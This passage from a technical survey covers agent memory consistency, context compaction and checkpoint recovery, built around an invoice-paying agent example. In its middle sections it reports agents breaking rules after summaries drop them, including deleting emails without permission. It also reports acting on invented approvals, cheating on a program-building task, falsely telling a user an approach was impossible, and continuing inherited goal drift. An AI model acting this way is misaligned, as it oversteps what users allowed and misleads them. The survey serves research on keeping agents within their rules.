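and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. In the example, 10:00 comes before 10:01, which comes before 10:02, and $500 differs from $300.

Giving each agent a snapshot, a fixed view of the memory as it was when the agent started, does not prevent this, because Copy A's view at 10:00 was accurate. The system must also make sure that nothing the agent read has changed by the time the agent saves. It can lock the records in advance, or check them when the agent saves and make it redo its work if they have changed.

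Khan arranges four faults into five levels, each of which includes the guarantees of the levels below it.

| Level | Fault that the level newly rules out | In the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | None | Either copy can overwrite the other |
| L1 | Stale generation | Copy A cannot save its $500 summary after the limit changes |
| L2 | Work that survives the withdrawal of something it relied on | If copy A withdraws the account number, the system also withdraws copy B's plan to use it |
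| L3 | Tool effects that happen in a different order from the one requested | "Record the approval" takes effect before "pay" |
| L4 | Calls to a tool that someone removed after the agent chose it | The agent cannot call a payment tool that the company has just withdrawn |

The order of the levels is a practical choice, and Khan notes that 24 orders are possible. The work adds proofs to older database theory. Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, confirmed 274 statements about the detectors and the systems that implement the levels. The proofs assume a single shared store without replicas and that the operating software's locks work correctly. They cover the order and freshness of records, not their accuracy, so a record with a false account number can satisfy every level.

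The practical tests cover less than the proofs do. Khan ran L1 protections with live agents. The L2 evidence comes from 600 sessions with three model families. In 120 of them, a supervising model withdrew a plan after another agent had acted on it. When Khan replayed those 120 sessions, the result that depended on the withdrawn plan survived in all of them without protection and in none with L2. L3 and L4 have proofs and synthetic tests but no full trial with live agents.

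The fault that L3 prevents also occurs in LangGraph, whose standard tool executor runs the calls from one model reply at the same time. Khan gave GPT-4o-mini five tools for setting up a database, with simulated delays. Whenever the model requested all five steps at once, they took effect in the wrong order, and in some runs live traffic started before the database existed. The conversation log still listed the results in the order requested, so someone reading it would have seen nothing wrong.

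Checking records at the end of each operation added about 8% to token use in one workload, and Khan could not detect a difference in most other comparisons. Each rejected save requires roughly one extra model generation, so the overhead rises with contention. Locking records in advance cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By default, the end-of-operation check skipped any agent that read a record but wrote nothing. In 3 of 100 sessions of one workload, such an agent passed on a stale decision in a message.

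How often these faults occur in practice is uncertain. Khan's detector found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from a public collection, but few of those runs had agents reading and then writing shared records. In a test built around a shared workspace, stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions. A detected fault doesn't always affect the agent's output. When Khan replaced the stale value with the fresh one, an agent reviewing a document changed its verdict in all 43 cases, while an agent writing a definition from scratch changed its result in none of 100.

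Simple lost updates are easier to find. Khan attached four agents to one shared memory block in Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, and asked each to add a step to a plan. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list vanished at the end of a run because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. Khan reproduced the loss and proved that a rule for merging updates prevents it.

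The levels also assume that everything one operation writes is saved together. Khan cites a bug report for AutoGen, another agent framework, in which the system saved a finished agent's output but not the queue entry that should have started the next agent. This is a half-done update like those in the four-record example, and no level covers it.

### Choosing between conflicting records

A system that detects a conflict still needs a rule for choosing between the $500 and $300 limits. The simplest rule is to keep the last write, which in the example is the wrong one.

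MemTxn follows a similar rule when answering questions, showing the model only the fact with the latest date when facts conflict. On a benchmark that defines the latest statement as correct, this raised the accuracy of five models by 17 to 24 points over ordinary semantic search. Which fact the rule selects depends on what the date records. If it is the time when copy A saved its summary, the rule selects $500. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) stores one period for when a fact holds in the world and another for when the system believed it, so that the two are not confused.

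Some memory systems use a language model to choose between conflicting writes. Wang points out that the model may choose differently when asked again. If a harness rebuilds the memory after a crash by replaying old events and consults the model again, it could end up with a different approval limit. Wang proposes logging each of the model's choices with its inputs and reusing it during replay. Wang proves, within a formal model of such systems, that consistent replay requires such a log, and found none in the deployed systems the audit covered.

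*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) resolves conflicting claims without a language model. It scores the claims by fixed rules and keeps both when the scores are close. It ignores an agent's reported confidence in its own claim, because the agent could inflate it. Keeping both limits is safe for the invoice agent only if something then makes it ask a person or apply the lower limit.

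### MemTX: saving a belief and acting on it

MemTX comes from a different group than the similarly named MemTxn. While MemTxn restores the memory after a damaged update, MemTX controls when several agents may rely on each other's records and what happens when one of those records turns out to be wrong. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) start by observing that most memory systems let every agent act on a record as soon as anyone has saved it.

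In MemTX, a record normally moves through five states: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. A record that drops out of this sequence is marked quarantined if it failed a check, superseded if a newer value replaced it, or revoked if it is permanently invalid. An agent works inside a transaction with a snapshot of the records it may see. At the usual settings, the snapshot excludes other agents' drafts. This prevents the dirty read, so copy B never sees the account number that copy A is still verifying.

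When copy A tries to commit a draft, MemTX makes four checks.

1. Evidence: the agent's stated confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has very high authority, such as direct input from the user.
2. Validity: the current time must fall within the period for which the record applies.
3. Conflict: if another agent has committed a rival value since the snapshot, the draft fails, whatever its authority. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and MemTX quarantines the draft for a person to review if two different sources have equal authority. This check also stops an agent from publishing facts that it derived from a private record.
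4. Dependencies: nothing that the draft relies on, directly or indirectly, may be awaiting revocation.

The conflict check stops copy A's late summary, because copy B committed the $300 limit after copy A took its snapshot.

MemTX also blocks tools whose effects the agent cannot undo, such as payments and emails, while any tentative record outside the snapshot is pending, including the agent's own drafts. Copy B therefore can't pay Harlow Ltd until copy A has committed or abandoned the new account number. If the harness has declared that a task involves external actions, MemTX also requires at least one action-safe record in the snapshot before it allows these tools to run.

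Both conditions are imprecise. Any action-safe record satisfies the stronger gate, even one unrelated to the payment. The other condition can block too many payments. Under the rule as stated, a copy that crashed with a draft open would delay every other agent's payments until the harness abandoned the draft.

### What the tests of MemTX found

Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases covering six kinds of fault, including stale late writes, dirty reads and failed rollbacks. Sixty were traps, and 30 were controls in which the agent had to complete a legitimate task, so a system could not score well by blocking everything. A harder set of 56 cases combined several faults. The eight baselines were the researchers' own versions of five published designs, plus three of those designs with one MemTX feature added. The table gives the share of cases each model completed correctly.

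| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best baseline, 90 cases | MemTX, 56 cases | Best baseline, 56 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX and one baseline were close enough on the main set to count as a tie. A separate test of 24 refund tasks measured how often agents took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. Agents using MemTX never did so with any model, while agents using the baseline that tied with it on GPT-5.5 did so 25% of the time.

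These comparisons somewhat favour MemTX because Li and colleagues designed each family in the harder set around one part of their system, so a baseline without that part was bound to fail. The scores show that the parts work against the faults they target, but are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary shared memory would run into those faults.

The main tests with language models also used only the weaker form of the gate. In separate runs, Li and colleagues required the stronger form for every task. It made almost no difference when the memory already held many action-safe records. In a new memory without them, it blocked legitimate work, and GPT-5.5's score on the harder set fell from 92.9% to 62.5%.

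Li and colleagues also checked the program itself by enumerating about 5.5 million states that it could reach with up to four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps. None broke the rules for the gate or for repairing derived records. Earlier checking had exposed a bug in which abandoning a transaction left some dependent records active. A search this small can't prove that larger systems are safe, but many concurrency bugs need only two or three participants.

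Two weaknesses remained in every system tested. After MemTX rejects copy A's late summary, copy A may try again. The new transaction's snapshot already includes the $300 limit, so the old figure no longer counts as late and can override that limit if its source has more authority. With three of the five models, every method failed to stop this retry. An agent can also copy private text into a shared summary without declaring where it came from. MemTX then has no link to check, and every model failed every such case. A harness could reduce the first problem by making the agent reread the current records before a retry. The second is harder to fix because it depends on the agent describing its sources correctly.

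### Repairing what agents derived from a wrong record

Correcting a record leaves in place the conclusions that agents drew from it. If copy A had committed the fraudulent account number, copy B might have saved a supplier profile and a payment schedule based on it. MemTX follows the recorded links from the withdrawn fact to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and quarantines summaries, profiles and search entries for rebuilding. It marks reversible tool actions for reversal and logs irreversible ones, such as a payment, as leaked.

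Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the harm from skipping this step. A simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, 6 of them wrong, and saved conclusions based on them before the corrections arrived. The model answered 90.7% of later questions correctly when the facts had been corrected but an outdated conclusion was still in memory, and 99.6% when that conclusion was removed.

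Not every derived conclusion needs repair when a fact behind it is corrected. Suppose an agent is allowed to skip approval if a supplier is trusted or if the order repeats every month. Both are true for one supplier, so the agent saves "no approval needed". If the supplier loses its trusted status, the conclusion is still right because the order still repeats every month. In the experiment, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong.

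This affects how much a memory system has to record. Chae and colleagues asked a language model to note which memories supported each conclusion. In chains of five steps, tracing these notes from a corrected fact found only half of the conclusions that depended on it, but at least 95% of those that needed repair. Random notes with the same number of links found about two thirds. The model's notes worked because they nearly always included enough facts to guarantee the conclusion, such as the monthly order in the example, so a change elsewhere couldn't make the conclusion wrong while those facts remained true.

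That argument requires a known rule for each conclusion, and the repair step recalculated the answer from all the facts in the rule, including any missing from the notes. An agent's impression that a supplier "seems reliable" has no such rule. For anything that can authorise a payment, MemTX's broader approach of withdrawing every derived belief seems better, since missing a withdrawal can lose money and an unnecessary one adds some work.

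Systems can also narrow the search for outdated records in stages. *TRACE* (2026) first collects every pair of records in which the newer one might invalidate the older, then checks the original observations to see whether the two conflict. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate an earlier travel plan, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't.

The result of rebuilding a withdrawn record is uncertain. *MemShift* (2026) notes that software build tools and databases benefit from marking derived data as out of date because their rebuilds are deterministic. But a language model that summarises the same sources again may leave out a different sentence.

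Sometimes it is simpler not to store the conclusion at all. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) considers an assistant that summarises a genuine pharmacy record, which the provider later withdraws as misfiled. Every check passed when the summary was written, but the summary is now wrong. On short records, rereading all the current sources cost less than any of the memory systems tested. With records of about 10,000 tokens, the memory systems became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but rereading only the permitted sources was cheapest at every length. If the company's payment rules fit on a page, the invoice agent can read that page before each payment instead of relying on its own summary.

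## Goals and rules lost when an agent summarises or rereads its notes

An agent's memory can pass every check on its files and records and still lead the agent to the wrong goal. At each call, the model works out what to do from the text it receives. For the invoice agent, that text might include the request "pay this week's invoices", the $500 rule and a note that invoice 17 may duplicate invoice 12. If the note is missing, the agent's task includes paying invoice 17, and if the rule is missing too, the task becomes paying every invoice without asking anyone. No error occurs, because the shorter text is still a valid instruction.

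This can happen without a crash, because harnesses routinely replace an agent's conversation with a summary.

### How compaction overwrites the conversation

Compaction works in four steps.

1. Trigger: the harness measures the conversation after each turn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history H in tokens (short pieces of text), L is the most the model can accept and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual fraction at 90 to 95%.
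2. Summary: a model, usually the one doing the task, writes a summary of the history.
3. Replacement: the harness puts the summary in the context in place of the history. The original may survive in a log on disk, but the model no longer sees it.
4. Continuation: the agent works from the summary. The next compaction summarises that summary along with the newer messages.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, summarising shortened 100,000-token histories by a factor of 182 on average. The resulting summaries were about as long as those of 10,000-token histories, so a rule in the longer history shares the same space with ten times as much material.

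Compaction is lossy, and none of the protections for files can detect the loss. The model dropped the $500 rule while composing the summary, before the write began. The checksum still matches because the harness stored exactly what the model wrote, and atomic replacement still installs the complete summary.

Harnesses can't stop compacting, because a session fails when its history no longer fits in the context window. In a test by its own developers, *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) raised the share of long coding sessions that ended in a correct fix by 12.3 percentage points.

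### From a lost rule to a broken one

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. Each run began with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, continued with harmless tasks and ended with a request for something the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent's tool call contained the forbidden action. Chen ran nine of these scenarios three times on each of seven models.

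With the full conversation in view, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the conversation had never contained the rule, the models did what it would have forbidden in 47% of runs.

The clearest evidence that omitting a rule from a summary causes violations comes from a test in which Chen edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 did well in the main test because of the summaries it wrote. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule 53% of the time. A harness that uses a cheaper model to write summaries could therefore cause an agent to break rules it would have followed with its own summaries.

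Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 points. The increase was 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. The $500 rule is specific to one organisation, so nothing in a model's training would suggest that a $740 payment needs approval.

Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries and always followed them with a forbidden request, so the 30% figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Raising the limit from 15 to 300 words increased the share of summaries that kept the rule from 23% to 88%. The effect still appeared in existing frameworks. With a LangGraph summariser, DeepSeek broke the rule in 13 of 20 runs. Chen also found that people who control text the agent reads can cause such losses deliberately.

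Wang and colleagues ran a similar test after a user reported that an agent had deleted her email. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the harness sent only messages such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (about 37%).

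### How many rules survive

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules, one at a time, into long histories of chat, tool use and research. On average, only 17% of the rules survived compaction, with results ranging from 0 to 98%. With the same summary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research histories and 6.7% in chats. Two of the eight methods didn't write summaries, and one of these kept only the last five turns, although the rule was in the first. Without those two methods, the average was about 23%. The chat histories were also unusually hard because each joined about 128 separate conversations.

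Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. When given a choice between a compliant and a non-compliant action after compaction, the model still chose the compliant one 80 to 86% of the time. Restating the constraint raised this to between 93 and 98%. Many of the lost constraints apparently required something the model would have done anyway.

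Agents can fail to follow a rule in a long history even without compaction. In the tool-use histories, a rule at the start of an intact 100,000-token conversation raised compliance only from 46% to 65%, while placing the rule after a summary raised it to at least 95%. Chen found no harm from length alone, but tested a history of only 5,900 tokens. A model that could hold the invoice agent's entire history might therefore still overlook the $500 rule.

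### Scores that hold steady while rules disappear

Salle and colleagues studied longer and more realistic work, in which agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch or trained small models. They ran four models in OpenCode and triggered compaction at limits between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every limit. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to the limit, and when reproducing papers it scored 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

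The program-building task came with three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth dropped 1.93, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The two GPT models also summarised more often, so part of the rise over time may be because they wrote more of the later summaries.

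Scores can stay level after compaction because the agent can reopen its code on disk and see what it has built. The rules were only in the conversation, and the score measured whether the program worked, not how the agent made it.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81% of them, but the losses varied by type:

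| Type of instruction | Share lost | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to build | 6.2% | "Produce a ledger with one line per invoice" |
| How to work | 35.9% | "Ask before paying more than $500" |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% | "Don't touch the reserve account" |

The 81% is far above the survival rates that Wang and colleagues report. The real sessions contained many instructions about what to build, which summaries tend to keep, and they ran in a different harness with different models. In both studies, rules about how to work were the least likely to survive.

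The studies differ on whether the loss causes misconduct. Some agents in the program-building task cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so a missing rule can't explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule could even cause its loss, because an agent that is already breaking it has little reason to repeat it in a summary. The evidence that losing a rule leads an agent to break it comes from the shorter, more artificial tests by Chen and by Wang and colleagues.

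### Lost decisions and invented approvals

A summary can keep the task and the rules and still lose a decision. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding session in which the agent had worked out how to do exactly what its user had asked, but compaction happened before it had built anything. The agent then produced a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

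Woolford and Suzuki reran the session from just before that point, 35 times with each of three compaction methods. Their own method, which keeps every user message and all the agent's visible prose word for word, preserved the plan about twice as often as either alternative. Without compaction, the agent kept to the plan in all 15 runs, so the failures are hard to attribute to ordinary variation in the model's output. However, the results come from one session, and the researchers were testing their own method.

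Summaries can also add false information. Woolford and Suzuki cite earlier work in which agents took unauthorised actions because summaries contained permissions that nothing in the history supported. If "the manager is reviewing invoice 17" in the invoice agent's log becomes "the manager reviewed invoice 17" in the summary, the agent could treat the payment as approved.

### Goals inherited from old conversations

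Researchers use the term goal drift for an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it over more than 100,000 tokens and found some drift in every agent they tested. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. An agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while other messages urged it to cut emissions. The researchers scored drift at each step t as

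GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (Gₜ − Mₜ) / Bₜ

where G is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it and B is the total budget. A portfolio entirely on goal scores 0, and one entirely off goal scores 1.

Drift stayed at or near 0 for 30 steps in every model except GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then gave each newer model the history of a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, even though the original goal was still in their instructions. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In another test, the researchers replaced the goal after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one.

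The experiment used 2025 models in an artificial setting, and Menon and colleagues got less consistent results in a simulated emergency room. It is still relevant to recovery because a restarted agent also inherits a history. If the invoice agent had been paying large invoices without approval before a crash, restoring both the $500 rule and the full log might not stop it from continuing to do so.

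### Notes handed to a new session

Many agents write a progress file for the next session to read. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much such notes help by interrupting coding agents at 181 points and having a new agent take over. The new agent always received the original task and the half-finished code, either alone or with the full log, a free-form summary or structured notes.

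| Model taking over | Steps without notes | Steps with either kind of notes | Solved without notes | Solved with either kind of notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 99 | 53–55 | 46.4% | 50.8–51.4% |
| Gemma | 49 | 33–39 | 42.5% | 43.6–44.2% |
| Devstral | 175 | 123–125 | 34.3% | 43.6–44.8% |

Without notes, the agents mainly had to repeat work. The difference in solved tasks was statistically significant only for Devstral. These results are reassuring for coding, where an agent can read the files and rerun the tests. But an agent that has lost its payment notes can't safely find out whether a payment went through by making it again.

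Wrong notes may do more harm than missing ones. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex also changed working code to fit the file, and 17 of those rewrites failed the project's own tests.

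Xu and Wu argue that the agents favoured the file because models learn to give instructions priority over the results of tool calls. The harness presents the file as an instruction, but the model sees the code only when a tool returns it. Adding one sentence that told the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

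In these projects the code was always right, but a crash may damage the workspace rather than the notes. If the ledger is half-written and the progress file is accurate, the same instruction would lead the agent to trust the wrong record. The invoice agent would be safer checking with the payment service when the two conflict.

KC and Budathoki removed notes completely, and Xu and Wu used complete but outdated ones. Neither experiment covers a progress file that stops partway through. A cut-off list of finished payments could plausibly be worse than no list, because the agent might treat every invoice missing from it as unpaid.

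The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests testing a progress file by starting a clean session with only that file and seeing whether the agent can name the finished work, the open issues and the next check. The handbook also advises writing limits out in full rather than referring to the old conversation, which the new session can't access.

### Mistakes that an agent remembers

Some agents store records of past tasks and use them as examples for similar new ones. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed that this can make an agent repeat its own mistakes. They tested agents for querying health records, planning a car's path and detecting network attacks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The table gives each agent's success rate under three policies for saving records.

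| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond a fixed starting set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only tasks with correct results | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent copied the stored answer. To confirm that errors in the records were hurting performance, Xiong and colleagues replaced the stored driving answers with correct ones, and performance immediately improved. The selective policy relied on known correct answers, which a working agent rarely has. When a language model chose which tasks to save instead, the driving agent did worse than with the fixed set.

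Deleting a bad record may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape an agent's actions, and how the agent can later derive the same rule again from the record of those actions. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly concludes that payments to Harlow Ltd never need approval, and makes five without asking. If someone deletes the conclusion, the records of those payments still appear to support it. The paper reports links between earlier and later faulty rules that are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

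Their remedy is to keep the raw records, write fresh guidance for each task and discard that guidance afterwards. This gave the best success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The method stops an agent from reusing a bad rule directly, but the old payments can still mislead it.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct protection against compaction is to keep rules in a separate list that the harness never summarises, and to add that list word for word after each summary. Chen calls this constraint pinning. In the main test, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full conversation.

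A system must identify which sentences are rules before it can preserve them. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list. The list captured 90 to 95% of the rules, and agents that received it complied 93 to 96% of the time. Processing a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds. Asking for rules in the summary prompt requires no extra model, but in the chat histories it raised rule survival only from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

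The small model reads only what the user writes, so the list would omit a $500 limit that came from a policy file. As described, the model also adds rules but never removes them, so if the manager lowered the limit to $300, the list could contain both limits. Pinned rules therefore need a trusted way to change them, separate from the conversation.

Pinning a rule also doesn't correct the rest of the summary. In the email experiment, restating "don't act until I tell you to" after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the original sessions, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting spam. An agent with that task and the restated rule could plausibly take "continue" as permission. It therefore makes sense to keep the original request word for word too. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work across compactions,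 does this. Keeping the original request protects only what was in it, and it takes up space. In one environment of *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for compaction, the instructions that stay outside the summary run to about 30,000 characters.

### Keeping the log, checking the summary and enforcing limits

Saving the full conversation to disk before each compaction makes the loss recoverable in principle. Salle and colleagues tried this and told the agent where to find the file. Scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores don't measure whether the agents recovered any rules, but as Woolford and Suzuki point out, an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to look for it. The saved conversation is more useful to the harness, which can rebuild a list of rules from it, and to people investigating a wrong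 payment.

The harness can also check each summary before using it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, divide this work between code and a model. Code can check that identifiers such as invoice numbers are still in the summary, but a model has to check the rules, because a summary may paraphrase them. The harness first extracts the rules from the user's messages, then the model checks whether each one is still in the summary, and code rejects or repairs the summary if any is missing. This requires at least one extra model call and can't catch a rule that the extraction missed. To catch invented approvals, the harness would also have to match every approval in the summary to one it has on record.

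Of these remedies, only enforcing a limit in code works even if the model never sees the rule. Yet Shah and Kathrotia cite research that found no matching control in the harness for 84 to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files. They recommend storing approvals outside the prompt, with a count of how often the agent has used each one, so that a faulty summary can't make a used-up approval valid again.

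Somebody has to write and maintain each control, and it must cover every tool that can move money. A payment tool that blocks unapproved sums above $500 would still pay a $400 invoice a second time if the only warning against paying it again was a note that the summary left out.

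## What a checkpoint saves and what it leaves out

A checkpoint copies stored state exactly, so unlike a summary, it can't drop or reword a rule. But a restore brings back only the state the checkpoint covered, called its recovery boundary. *Safe to Resume?* sorts the twelve systems it examines into three groups by recovery boundary. Some save the agent framework's state, some save workspace files, and some save a whole sandbox, an isolated environment, often a virtual machine, where the agent runs commands.

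Suppose the invoice agent crashes and the harness restores a checkpoint from ten minutes earlier. The table shows which parts return to their earlier state.

| Part | Framework state | Workspace files | Whole sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation log | Yes | In some systems | Only if the harness runs inside the sandbox |
| Invoices and ledger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running programs and their memory | No | No | Yes |
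| Payments already sent | No | No | No |

In simplified form, *Safe to Resume?* describes the result of a restore as

X = (s, ρ, W)

Here s is the saved state of everything inside the boundary, and W is the outside world at the moment of the restore. The agent's parts outside the boundary have state ρ, which may be current, restarted or rebuilt from another source. The restored agent can therefore combine state from different times.

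### Framework state

LangGraph saves a snapshot at the end of each superstep, according to *Checkpointers*, LangChain's documentation for the Python version. The snapshot contains the data gathered so far and lists the steps due to run next. If the invoice agent's steps are "read invoice", "pay" and "update ledger", the snapshot after "pay" contains the receipt and lists "update ledger" as next. If one of several parallel steps fails, LangGraph keeps the output of those that finished.

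A LangGraph setting controls when the snapshot reaches storage. In Python, "exit" saves only when the run ends, so a crash partway through loses the whole run's progress. The "async" option saves while the next step is running, and "sync" finishes saving before the next step starts.

The JavaScript version uses the same names, but LangChain's *Checkpointers* for that version describes a weaker form of "sync". Later steps can start before the save completes, and LangGraph waits for unfinished saves only at the end of the run. Choosing "sync" would therefore ensure that the receipt is stored before the ledger update if the developer uses Python, but not JavaScript. If the process crashes before the first checkpoint reaches storage, the run looks as if it had never started. LangChain suggests recording accepted requests in a separate store.

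In CrewAI, a group of agents works through a list of tasks. By default, CrewAI saves their configuration, memory, progress and outputs after each finished task. If a developer defines "pay this week's invoices" as a single task, a crash after the ninth payment sends the agent back to a checkpoint saved before the first payment. Developers can save after every model call instead, but this creates many more files.

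A checkpoint may also be missing because the save failed. When an automatic save fails, CrewAI logs the error and continues the run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documents a similar default in Hawk, its evaluation software. A Hawk run can therefore finish without a single usable checkpoint. Continuing is reasonable for work that someone can run again, but an agent that makes payments should stop when it can't save.

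### Workspace files

Cline, a coding agent that runs inside an editor, saves the project's files after each file edit or command. It stores them in a separate "shadow" Git repository, so the user's own version history stays unchanged. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, users can restore the files, the conversation, or both.

Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, can save files before changing them. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that the feature is off by default and creates at most one checkpoint per directory in each conversation turn. If the agent edits the ledger five times in one turn, the user can return only to the version from before the first edit. Hermes also skips files larger than 10 MB and directories with more than 50,000 files, and it takes no checkpoints when the agent's commands run in a container.

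A rollback in Hermes restores the files and removes the latest conversation turn, so that the agent's context matches the files. By default, it preserves the user's own edits by skipping any file that differs from what Hermes's file-writing tools last wrote. But an agent can also edit files through shell commands, and the check, as the documentation describes it, would treat those changes as the user's and keep them.

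### Whole sandboxes

E2B rents out cloud sandboxes for agents. When a developer requests a snapshot, E2B briefly pauses the sandbox and copies its files and memory, including running programs. Taking the snapshot drops open network connections. To restore, the developer starts a new sandbox from the snapshot, and the programs continue from where they were.

E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a smaller, faster kind of snapshot that leaves out memory. A sandbox restored this way reboots, so its files are still there, but someone has to restart the programs.

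Memory can contain settings the agent depends on. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, notes that many agents work through one long terminal session and rely on its current directory, variables and background jobs. If the invoice agent selects a bank account by setting a terminal variable, a snapshot of only the files would not include that choice.

DAPLab compared several ways of saving state while an agent searched for solutions to command-line tasks. A method that saved files and program memory but not the terminal session did worse than one that saved only files. Its checkpoints took longer, and the missing session confused the agent. The lab was presenting its own system, which also saves the terminal session and did best. Still, the result suggests that saving more state doesn't always help if an important part is missing.

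Even a complete sandbox snapshot may leave out the conversation. In many systems the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so the conversation log needs its own checkpoint.

### Consistent cuts

When a checkpoint has several parts, the harness has to save them at compatible moments. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), showed how a group of communicating computers can record their joint state without stopping. The recorded state is a consistent cut if no saved part shows the result of an event that another saved part has not yet recorded. In symbols, let e → f mean that event e came before event f and could have influenced it. A set C of recorded events is a consistent cut if

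f ∈ C and e → f together imply e ∈ C

Suppose the invoice agent adds invoice 17 to its ledger. The log records the request, the workspace gains a line for $740, and the log records that the write succeeded. If the harness copies the log and the workspace at different moments, it can save six combinations:

| Saved log | Saved ledger | Consistent? | After a restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | No line | Yes | The agent adds the line |
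| No request | Line present | No | The agent may add the line again |
| Request only | No line | Yes | The harness must still carry out the request |
| Request only | Line present | Yes | The harness must still deliver the result |
| Request and result | No line | No | The agent relies on a total that is $740 short |
| Request and result | Line present | Yes | The agent continues normally |

In both rows where the log has only the request, a message is in transit between the log and the workspace. The method in *Distributed Snapshots* accounts for such messages by recording them along with the state of each computer. *Checkpointing* describes how Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, similarly saves the pending tool call with the files and the conversation, then proposes the call again after a restore.

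Agents have a simpler option than the computers in the 1985 paper because they regularly stop to wait for the model. The harness can save everything during that wait, when no tool call is in progress. Background programs may still be changing files, so the harness has to pause them or capture them too.

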